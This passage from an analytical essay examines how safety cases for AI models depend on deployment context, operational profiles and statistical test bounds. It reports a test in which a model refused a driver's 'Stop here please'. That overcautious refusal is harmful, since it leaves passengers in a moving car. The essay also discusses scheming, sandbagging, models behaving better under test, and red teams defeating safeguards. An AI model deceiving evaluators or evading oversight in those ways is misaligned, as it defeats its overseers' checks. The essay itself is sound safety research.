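| Exclusions | Emergencies, and decisions about hiring, credit or school admissions | A filter detects an emergency, or a user uploads several people's applications |
| Safeguards | Filters for crises and dangerous content are running | An hourly test message gets past a filter |

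The rows for inputs and tools are the easiest to check, because the company's own software controls both. Age is harder, since a 15-year-old can claim to be 30. Sectors are also hard to check, because a general question about a drug can gradually turn into advice about one person's treatment, and reasonable reviewers may disagree about when this happened.

The sector limit therefore applies to a sample of conversations. If a share $p$ of conversations crosses the line, the chance that reviewers find at least one in a sample of $n$ is

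$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p$ = 1/200, reviewers would need to read about 600 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and considerably more to estimate the rate precisely. The company should work out the cost of human review before relying on a sign that depends on it.

A more specific statement also covers less of what people do. The safety claim applies only when all seven conditions hold. If each condition held in 97% of conversations, independently of the others, all seven would hold in about 81% ($0.97^7$). The real figure could be higher because the failures would probably overlap. For example, a child who gets past the age check may also ask for things on the exclusion list. But a company that looks at one row at a time may still greatly overestimate how much of its traffic the evidence covers.

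Some conditions also have to be stated in combination, as with ISO's lower speed limit for rain. If the company has tested photos only of English documents, the table's separate limits on languages and photos would wrongly allow a photo of a Spanish prescription. The company would have to add a limit on the combination or run the missing tests.

The table leaves out an important assumption, that users check an answer before they act on it. The company may be relying on this, much as Tesla relied on drivers to watch the road, but chat logs will rarely show whether users do it. The company could remove the assumption from its argument, or it could mark it as unsupported, as Goal Structuring Notation allows, and plan a study of how people use the answers.

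### The objection that a general-purpose model has no domain

Many people would object that customers pay for a general-purpose model because they can use it for things its maker didn't anticipate, and that people who want to misuse it won't consult the exclusion list. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt et al., 2024), written mostly by researchers at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, accepts a version of this objection. It calls constructing an equivalent of the ODD for such models "practically impossible", because nobody can describe all the possible inputs systematically.

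They propose assessing applications instead, because they think no amount of evidence could cover an open-ended set of tasks in unlimited settings. Goals such as accuracy, fairness and privacy can also conflict, and nobody can decide how to balance them without knowing what the system is for. Even a single task is too broad to assess without its setting. Software that recognises people can switch on a porch light or help drive a train, and missing a person matters far more in the second case.

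The boundaries can be quite clear once the task is fixed. Mock and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model had to work out which side of a coin was facing up after a series of flips. The domain was texts with at most two flips, so a text with three was outside it. They also describe a chatbot that troubleshoots internet connections, for which a cake recipe is outside the domain.

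This is a good reply where the application is narrow, but it is less convincing for a general assistant, which is itself an application with an open-ended purpose. The AI Act has a category for such products, "general-purpose AI systems", and the cake recipe would be a normal request for one.

I think a better reply for these products is that a context statement limits the claim and doesn't have to limit the product.

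Meta states that it evaluated Llama 4 in 12 languages but lets developers use it in others. The product stays general, and customers can see where they need their own evidence.

A company could use a statement of intended context to avoid responsibility while still earning money from uses it hasn't assessed. The EU's draft position on terms of service would help prevent this, as would comparing the statement with actual use. If a third of an assistant's conversations fall outside the stated context, the company should either extend its tests or admit that its safety argument covers only the other two thirds.

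A developer arguing that a model won't help someone build a weapon can't assume that this person will respect the intended use. But the argument still depends on context, except perhaps where the developer can show that the model lacks the dangerous ability in any setting. It may hold only if the filters are running, the attacker has no tools beyond those available to ordinary customers, and nobody has stolen the weights. The developer can monitor and enforce these conditions itself, and should base claims about misuse on such conditions rather than on the user's good behaviour.

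Part of the objection remains. However long the lists of sectors and exclusions are, people will keep finding uses for a general assistant that fit neither. A company can deal with this honestly by keeping a broad list of what customers may do and a narrower list of what its evidence covers. Such uses are then allowed but unassessed, and for a popular assistant they could be a large share of all use.

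## Context assumptions in published safety arguments for frontier models

The conditions a developer needs to write down depend on the kind of safety argument it makes. For misuse, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. An inability argument aims to show that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. If it is, the developer needs an argument from safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, also describe an argument from good behaviour, which holds that the model could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it reliably does what its developer intended. They are sceptical of another proposal, in which a second AI system is used to confirm that the first is safe, because both might fail in the same way.

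### What each kind of argument takes for granted

An inability argument requires few assumptions about users, because if a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, it doesn't matter much who is asking. But it requires strong assumptions about the tools and other help the model will have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with web access and other software. Developers also use "scaffolding", extra software that lets a model plan ahead and act on its surroundings. A test of the model alone may therefore understate what a customer's version can do, especially if an expert corrects its mistakes.

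For an argument from safeguards, the most detailed public example is by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their hypothetical developer runs an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm, and has to show that its safeguards make this too difficult:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests. A red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, tries to get them answered, and the developer records how long this takes.
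2. The developer adds time for account bans, which it tests separately.
3. A quantitative model converts these times into an estimate of risk, based on how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying and how likely they are to succeed.

The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist if the assistant weren't available. The difference has to stay below a threshold $T$:

$$R_{\text{with assistant}} - R_{\text{without assistant}} < T$$

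Clymer and colleagues state their context assumptions as claims that need support. For example, they limit the threat to one route to harm and to novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The test requests must represent what these people would ask, and the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the deployed ones. The safeguards must also stay in place for as long as the assistant is available. This makes it easy to challenge each assumption separately. For instance, the red team's results don't cover a well-funded group, because it isn't a novice. The argument also doesn't cover models with downloadable weights, since anyone who runs one can leave the filters off.

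Safety arguments can easily take for granted that safeguards are running. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters didn't run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A safety claim could still have been true of Anthropic's public products during those eleven months, but it would have been unsupported if it covered every setting where people used the model.

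A model's name may not be enough to identify what a claim covers. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters and Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. An argument that relies on Fable 5's filters doesn't carry over to Mythos 5, although an inability argument about the weights might.

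An argument from good behaviour assumes that tests resemble real use. It can fail if users put the model in situations that the tests left out, or if the model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. Other kinds of argument don't entirely avoid this assumption. Clymer and colleagues also need it, since a model might refuse harmful requests only while it is under evaluation. An inability argument can fail if the model deliberately performs badly on tests of its abilities (sandbagging).

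Each of these arguments also describes the situation at a particular time. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes the situation on 15 July, before the release of Opus 5. A customer who switched to Opus 5 would need to ask whether the conclusions still held. Anthropic's risk report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes a section on observations that could change the company's assessment, which is useful because conclusions can become outdated.

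### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. It also needs basic situational awareness, which includes knowing how people deploy and oversee models like itself and being able to use that knowledge.
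- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, judging by its results on test tasks.

Write $H$ for the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, $S$ for stealth and $A$ for situational awareness. The argument is then

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

This is valid, and it has the practical advantage that the developer only needs to rule out one of the two abilities. But the first premise rests on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that oversight of its staff had historically prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. If $O$ means that such oversight is in place, the premise is really

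$$O \Rightarrow \big(H \Rightarrow (S \land A)\big)$$

In a company without the oversight $O$, Gemini would get the same test results, but nobody could conclude from them that it was unable to cause severe harm. Oversight is therefore a context assumption, like the attentive driver in Tesla's argument about Autopilot.

### What the external reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. Much of the reviewers' difficulty was in working out what the safety case covered.

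DeepMind limited the claim to "internal deployment". The reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant some teams at DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. They also found no description of the system, so the claim might have been about the language model alone or about the model with tools, long-term memory and filters.

The safety case did not define "severe harm" either. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as harm significant to humanity and left society to decide what qualified. The reviewers therefore chose their own threshold for a single incident: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

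The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the premise about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software newly installed at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, yet neither error was stopped in time. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could do the same, but they make it harder to maintain that ordinary oversight stops anyone without exceptional stealth from causing severe harm.

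The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They also asked how long the argument was supposed to hold. Situational awareness is useful in a product, so DeepMind would probably be trying to improve the ability whose absence supported its claim.

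The reviewers held DeepMind's safety case to the demanding standard of one that supports a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it that way or published it as exploratory research. They praised it as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, which also gave them much more to criticise. They had little contact with DeepMind, which might have been able to answer some of their questions about scope.

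METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on non-public material from Anthropic for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It still concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development.

### A robot maker tries to reuse the argument

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether a customer could use the same safety case. The team, which included the leader of the DeepMind review, invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The company already has a safety case for code written by people,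 so its safety team only has to address the new risks.

It would have been convenient for RobotCorp to take DeepMind's claim as given and build on it. Barrett and colleagues found three obstacles.

DeepMind's inability case was about Google, where DeepMind could make assumptions about oversight within its own organisation. RobotCorp would be buying the model without that oversight, so the assumption $O$ might be false. Barrett and colleagues therefore argue that the case was really a control case, which relies on measures around the model. A true inability case would hold in any customer's company.

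**The threshold was much too high.** RobotCorp defined unacceptable harm as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. A robot that crushed one worker would easily exceed this limit but come nowhere near the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. If $L$ is the loss in dollars, then

$$P(L > 10^7) \geq P(L > 10^9)$$

so evidence that billion-dollar losses are very unlikely puts no upper limit on the chance of a $10 million loss. The hundredfold gap is partly the reviewers' doing, since they chose the billion-dollar figure, but a threshold of harm to humanity would hardly have suited RobotCorp better.

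DeepMind had listed some objections that were still unresolved, and the reviewers had added more. For example, tools and memory might give the agent stealth abilities that the tested model lacked, and a situationally aware model might recognise the tests. A research paper can leave such questions for later work, but a company that relies on the paper to protect its workers takes on the unresolved risk.

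The team first narrowed the plan from general use of Gemini to a coding agent for product developers. It then drafted a new claim that the agent and its updates had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Most of the evidence for this claim didn't exist yet, so the team also changed RobotCorp's decision to whether to pay for more safety work, leaving deployment for later. The team planned to drop DeepMind's inability argument from any future version.

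Four people carried out this role-playing exercise over 12 weeks, mainly to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety case. DeepMind had never offered its argument to customers, so the failure to reuse it doesn't show that the argument was unfit for its original purpose. But many real companies are in RobotCorp's position, and Barrett and colleagues say AI developers don't currently supply safety cases written for such companies.

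### Assumptions of use

The car industry has a standard way to deal with unknown deployment contexts. The maker of an electronic part often doesn't know which vehicle will contain it, so ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, lets it develop the part as a "safety element out of context". The maker assumes certain requirements and surroundings, designs the part for them and gives the carmaker a list of these assumptions. The carmaker has to check whether each one is true of its vehicle. If any is false, the safety claim doesn't hold until somebody changes the design or does further safety work.

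IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires a safety manual that tells the integrator how to use a component safely. The European railway standard EN 50129 has "safety application conditions", which the equipment's operator must observe. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply something similar with their models. They also ask for a list of the ways the model can fail or be attacked, and for test results that specify the exact configuration tested.

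For RobotCorp, a provider's assumptions of use might look like the following invented examples:

| Assumption of use | What RobotCorp would have to show |
|---|---|
| The agent uses the tested model version and has only a code editor and a test runner | A record of the configuration, and new tests after any change |
| A second engineer approves every change before it reaches a robot | Approval records that identify both people |
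| The agent can't alter the robot's limits on force and speed | Hardware that enforces the limits whatever the software does |
| Outsiders can't give the agent instructions | Controls on the documents and web pages it reads |

RobotCorp's draft safety case already has a condition of this kind. Its claim about catching harmful code applies only to one model version, one scaffold and one set of permissions. After any update, the agent may propose changes but can't add them to the product until the team has repeated its checks. Repeating them would be expensive if the provider updated its model every few weeks, and RobotCorp should know this before it signs a contract.

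Such a list may be hard to write for a general-purpose model. McDermid and colleagues report that out-of-context analysis is difficult even for a flat electric motor in a car. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, use one for the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. The engineers have to analyse every arrangement, not only the one the manufacturer eventually builds. A language model has far more possible arrangements than a motor.

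A provider could instead publish assumptions for a few common configurations, such as a coding agent with specified tools, and make no claim about the rest. A greater danger is that the provider protects itself with assumptions that customers can't meet. Assuming that a competent person checks every output would make almost any model look safe, but a customer who bought the model to save time is unlikely to check them all. Customers should ask for evidence that someone has met each assumption in practice.

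### Judging the model or judging its use

These problems stem from a disagreement about where safety work should take place. McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" for safety work on the model itself, such as testing whether it can help with weapons or evade human control. "Downstream" safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product where people use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it may touch frail people. For the same robot in a factory, the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to turn off its autonomy before they approach.

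The best argument for upstream work is that some abilities are a concern in every deployment context. Habli and colleagues generally insist on context, but they make an exception for models that can hide their behaviour during tests or undermine oversight. They want developers to rule out these abilities with high confidence before anyone knows what the product will be. A fault in a widely used model could also affect thousands of products at once. McDermid and colleagues compare such risks to an aircraft engine that breaks apart and cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines together. Often only the developer can address the cause, because customers of a closed model can't inspect its training data or change how it learned.

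The case for downstream work begins with the need for a setting in which a model can cause harm. Even in the bioweapon example, Habli and colleagues point out, someone must have hostile intentions and the necessary resources. Test results are also hard to interpret without a setting. Safety engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, whereas attempts to defeat a model's safeguards can succeed tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues say that whether such a success rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used.

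Upstream safety measures can create a downstream hazard. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four language models in Talk2Drive, open-source software that turns a driver's spoken requests into commands for a car. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it couldn't assist with that request. Refusal is usually the cautious response for a chatbot, but here it would have left the car moving.

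The three newer models all chose to stop. One refusal by an old model in a test with 30 commands is weak evidence of how often such refusals happen, and the researchers present it only as proof that they can. The newer models had a different problem, which was that they responded more slowly. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest of the four, with an average response time of 1.8 seconds, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds. There would be no reason to count a slow answer as dangerous in a general safety test of the model.

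Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, extend the criticism to frontier safety cases in general. They object that AI researchers borrow the safety case from industries such as aviation but leave out much of the method. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout design, not merely because test flights didn't crash. They also question definitions of catastrophe that begin at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, since it is unclear why a model with badly specified goals should become a hazard only at that point.

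The critics' argument from tradition is weaker than it seems, because there is little robust evidence that safety cases work even in the older industries, so departing from the usual method isn't necessarily a mistake. The RobotCorp exercise is more persuasive because it identifies a decision that the upstream argument couldn't support. The critics aren't fully independent of one another, since Habli is an author of all four works that make the downstream case here.

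In practice the disagreement is mostly about emphasis, and Habli and colleagues propose a structure that includes both. The argument about the general-purpose model becomes a module in a larger argument that covers the product's hazards, its users and the other controls. This structure would have helped RobotCorp see what was missing, but somebody still has to translate the model's general weaknesses into particular hazards. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany. Besides knowing that models can perform worse on unfamiliar data, the engineers need to ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since a smaller sign may be detected too late. McDermid and colleagues regard a general method for translating weaknesses into hazards as an open research problem.

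## How far test results carry over to a different mix of use

A general-purpose model can stay within its stated context and still fail more often because some groups start to use it more than others. Suppose a company tests an assistant on a realistic sample of conversations and then signs a contract with a pharmacy chain. The model, languages and permitted topics stay the same, but a larger share of conversations is now about medicines. The company measured its failure rate on the old mix and needs to know how wrong that figure could be for the new one.

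Software engineers call such a mix an operational profile. It lists the users, inputs and tasks that a system handles, with the share of each. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) set out a systematic way to build a profile and use it to guide testing. In an example from Musa (1999), fax calls make up 15% of what a telephone service processes. An ODD would only specify whether the service handles fax calls at all.

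The mix of use matters because a fault does harm only when somebody triggers it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Fixing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that users trigger every five years would prevent 0.2.

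### The same model with two mixes

Write $w_i$ for the share of conversations that come from group $i$, and $r_i$ for the failure rate in that group. The overall failure rate is the sum over all the groups:

$$R = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

The pharmacy contract might change the mix as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Failure rate | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general questions | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 60% |
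| B: questions about medicines | 1 in 500 | 5% | 40% |

$$R_{old} = 0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.002 = 0.000195 = 0.0195\%$$

$$R_{new} = 0.60 \times 0.0001 + 0.40 \times 0.002 = 0.00086 = 0.086\%$$

The overall rate is more than four times higher, although nobody has changed the model.

The mix of use matters more when a model's accuracy varies more between types of question. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested several models on two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 91% of one set correctly and 55% of the other. By the formula above, a user who draws 90% of their questions from the easier set would get wrong answers about 13% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 41% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%,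 so its error rate would rise only from about 11% to 15%. These mixes are hypothetical, and nobody measured how often real users ask such questions.

With the formula, a company can also test on a different mix from the one it expects. It could run half its tests on questions about medicines, where failures are more common and so easier to measure, and then weight the results by each type of question's share of real use. Zhao recommends this kind of correction for tests that deliberately look for failures. Without it, a hard benchmark that is good for finding faults may give a poor estimate of how often users will meet them.

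### Two limits on the new failure rate

A company that knows the failure rate in each group can calculate the new overall rate. Often a company knows only the old overall rate, perhaps because nobody recorded which group each failure came from. It can still put bounds on the new rate if it knows how each group's share of use has changed.

One way is to use the total variation distance, which is the share of use that has moved between groups:

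$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_i^{new} - w_i^{old}| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35$$

In the worst case, every conversation that moved used to succeed and now fails. The new failure rate is therefore at most $R_{old} + D$, or about 35%. This bound is too loose to be useful for a system that fails less than once in a thousand conversations. It would be more helpful if the original failure rate were 20% and only 1% of use had moved.

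The other way is to look at how much each group has grown relative to its old share. The new rate can be rewritten as

$$R_{new} = \sum_i \frac{w_i^{new}}{w_i^{old}}\; w_i^{old}\, r_i \;\leq\; M\, R_{old}$$

where $M$ is the largest ratio of new to old share. The first step is a standard identity in machine learning, which *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses in a more general form. Group B has grown from 5% to 40%, so $M$ is 8 and the new rate is at most $8 \times 0.0195\% = 0.156\%$.

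This bound is less than twice the true figure of 0.086%. It would be exact if all the old failures had come from group B, but only about half did. It works well for rare failures because it scales with the failure rate, whereas the total variation bound adds 35 percentage points regardless of that rate.

### Changes within a group, and groups with no tests

Both limits assume that the failure rate within each group stays the same when the mix of use changes. Machine learning researchers call this kind of change covariate shift. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) describes its classical form, in which the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input doesn't.

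This assumption is easier to defend for single inputs than for broad groups. The pharmacy's customers may be older than the assistant's previous users and take several medicines at once. If their questions make the assistant fail once in 100 conversations instead of once in 500, the overall rate becomes

$$0.60 \times 0.0001 + 0.40 \times 0.01 = 0.00406 = 0.41\%$$

which is well above the supposed maximum of 0.156%. The shares are correct, but "questions about medicines" now means something different.

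A model's accuracy can also depend on how a prompt is worded. Zhao cites an experiment with LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model, in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A profile that counts all these prompts as one task would miss the difference. Zhao therefore wants assessors to model how users phrase each task as well as how often they ask for it.

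The company could divide its users into smaller groups, which makes it more plausible that the failure rate within each group stays constant. But it would then have fewer tests in each group, and some groups would have none. An untested group's old share is zero, so the ratio of its new share to its old share has no finite value. If Portuguese speakers make up 10% of the new conversations and the company has never tested Portuguese, the data are consistent with failure in all of those conversations, and so with an overall failure rate above 10%. Zhao points out that reweighting cannot fix this, because there are no Portuguese results to reweight.

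### What a clean test record shows

So far, the old failure rate has been treated as known. In practice, the company has to estimate it and may have seen no failures at all.

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

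By the rule of three, after 3,000 conversations without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need 30,000 conversations without a failure. For very rare events, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) quotes an earlier estimate that an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was as safe as a human driver.

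*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows that this bound grows by the same ratio $M$ when the mix changes. The paper is about systems that shut down nuclear reactors, but its result also applies to the pharmacy example.

If the company drew its 3,000 clean conversations from the old mix, it had a better than even chance of seeing no failures at the failure rates above. Only 150 of those conversations were about medicines. Once medicines make up 40% of use, the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. The 3,000 clean conversations then support no tighter a bound than $3{,}000/8 = 375$ clean conversations from the new mix would.

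Bishop and Povyakalo give a more extreme example, in which only six of 3,000 failure-free tests covered the rarest of five types of event. When this type grew from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, the upper bound on the failure rate rose about fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4%. With 300 extra tests of the rare type, the bound would have risen only to about 0.22%.

This is encouraging, because 300 tests is just 10% more work. A company that isn't sure who its users will be should probably test rare groups much more heavily than their expected share suggests, though it can do this only for groups it has thought of.

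### Reusing winter driving in summer

The rule of three does not count experience in a related setting. IEC 61508 also accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this restriction wastes useful evidence, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable.

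In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (August 2026) proposed a middle course for automated cars. Their example is a car that has driven safely in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The car stays the same, but they treat the two periods as different target operational domains, each with its own mix of scenarios.

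The method is Bayesian, which means that the assessor starts with a prior (a statement of how likely each possible failure rate is) and updates it using the test results. Assessors rarely have grounds for a complete prior, so they supply only a few constraints. The method then considers every prior that satisfies them and reports the lowest resulting confidence. Its inputs in the example are:

- 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios.
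- 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter.
- The number of scenarios driven without a failure in each season.
- The claim to be supported, which is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

The key assumption is that summer is no worse than winter. It rests on the finding that adverse scenarios, such as heavy traffic in poor light, make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving (also invented figures). These figures make the assumption plausible, but the 90% is still a judgement rather than a number calculated from them.

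After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, the reported confidence in the claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, and further winter scenarios add very little. The paper estimates that those 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 more summer ones would.

To see why the old evidence stops helping, consider one prior that satisfies all the constraints:

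| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Never fails | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

A single clean winter scenario rules out the second row, and many make the third row unlikely. But only summer driving can count against the last row, in which the car is perfect in winter and too dangerous in summer.

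The same table suggests that the paper's figures are too high. With 200 clean summer scenarios, this prior gives a confidence of 0.827 without winter evidence and 0.847 with 1,000 winter scenarios, and a guaranteed minimum can't exceed those values. The paper omits its proof, so it may rely on a further, unstated constraint. The general pattern holds either way. With this prior, winter driving never raises the confidence above about 0.86, and beyond roughly 2,200 winter scenarios, adding more slowly lowers the confidence.

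That last effect is strange but not new. Zhao, Salako and colleagues had found it in 2020, when they considered a car that moves from City A to City B. After 69 million miles without a fatality in City A, the company wants to claim 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver in City B. The distance it must still drive there depends heavily on its confidence that City B is no worse:

| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed in City B |
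|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

These figures assume 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver in City A. With that confidence, 69 million miles are enough for City A. The assumption for City B is weaker, only that it is probably no worse, and 20% doubt about this means that many more miles are needed there. An extremely long clean record in City A can also increase the miles needed in City B, because such a record makes it more likely that City A was unusually easy for the car.

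The claim that the failure rate in real use will be "no worse" than in testing therefore needs good grounds. Salako, Strigini and Zhao describe a test environment that can provide them. The tester makes the difficult types of task more common than they will be in real use, while keeping the tasks within each type the same. Because the overall failure rate is a weighted sum of the rates for each type, it is then guaranteed to be lower in real use than in testing, provided the tester has correctly identified the difficult types.

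### Which assumptions a language model could meet

A reactor protection system suits these calculations well. Bishop and Povyakalo note that it resets after every shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next, and that its responses are easy to check. Before the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain could use its system, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000.

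The developer of a language model can freeze the version for the length of a test. Zhao, however, would count the system prompt, filters, search tools and routing as part of that version, and customers often can't control all of these. The winter-to-summer method doesn't yet cover software updates, which are left for future work.

The developer can also make trials roughly independent by starting a new session for each task, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues did. They say their reliability model doesn't apply to assistants with memory or to agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a developer collects 2,000 answers without a failure from 100 long conversations. If each conversation tends to go entirely well or entirely badly, this is closer to 100 trials than to 2,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.15% to 3%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically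 Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues for conservative methods that allow for doubt about independence, but these methods can't supply information missing from the tests.

Detecting failures is harder, because a wrong answer about a drug interaction can look fine to a human reviewer, and a second model used as a judge may have its own biases. If reviewers catch only a fraction $c$ of failures, a clean record supports a bound of $3/(cn)$ instead of $3/n$, so missing half the failures doubles the bound. To estimate $c$, the developer needs some cases where it knows the right answer.

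Developers of popular assistants have a lot of data on their current mix of use, and OpenAI has published a study of how people use ChatGPT. They know much less about the mix in a product that hasn't launched. A staged release can provide some of this data, and statistical tests can later show whether the mix has drifted.

The assumption that the new setting is no worse is probably the hardest to support. Weather records can show that a city has less rain in summer, and engineers have good reason to think rain makes driving harder, but no equivalent record shows how difficult a new group of users will be for a language model. The assumption is reasonable when a company removes a risky feature or expects fewer questions of a type it knows is difficult. It is much less reasonable when the company adds a language or moves from office workers to teenagers, because justifying it would require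 the failure rates the company is trying to avoid measuring.

The winter-to-summer method also requires a record with no failures, and language models often fail too frequently for that. Frequent failures make the statistics easier, since the developer can measure the rate directly. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a customer-support assistant may launch only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures in billing disputes is below 2.5%. Tests put the rate at 1.8% but the upper bound at 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support launching it. More tests might bring the bound down.

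None of these calculations works for deliberate misuse, because the shares in an operational profile describe people who choose their questions regardless of where the model is weak. An attacker looks for the group with the highest failure rate and keeps asking questions from it, so a weakness that ordinary users meet once in a million conversations may be the only one that matters for misuse.

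## Enforcing limits through usage policies, customer checks and access tiers

Companies can't estimate deliberate misuse from a sample of ordinary conversations, but they can try to limit who uses a model and for what. Such a limit usually starts as a rule in a usage policy. Without enforcement, users can ignore the rule, just as drivers could ignore Tesla's advice on where to use Autopilot. To rely on it in a safety argument, a company also needs customers who have agreed to it, some idea of who they are, software that gives each of them the right level of access, and a way to detect and act on violations.

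Anthropic prohibits using its Claude models to find or exploit weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's permission. This rule is hard to enforce by reading requests alone, because a bank's own security testers and a gang planning to rob the bank might type the same one.

### What the policies prohibit and require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who sends input to its models, including the customers of companies that build products on them. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Anthropic prohibits some uses for everybody, such as developing weapons or tracking people without their consent, and permits others with conditions. When a company uses Claude to rank job applicants, price insurance or recommend a treatment, a qualified person with the authority to change the output must review it before anyone acts on it. The company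 must also tell the person affected that it used AI. Anthropic previously applied such conditions only where consumers saw the output.

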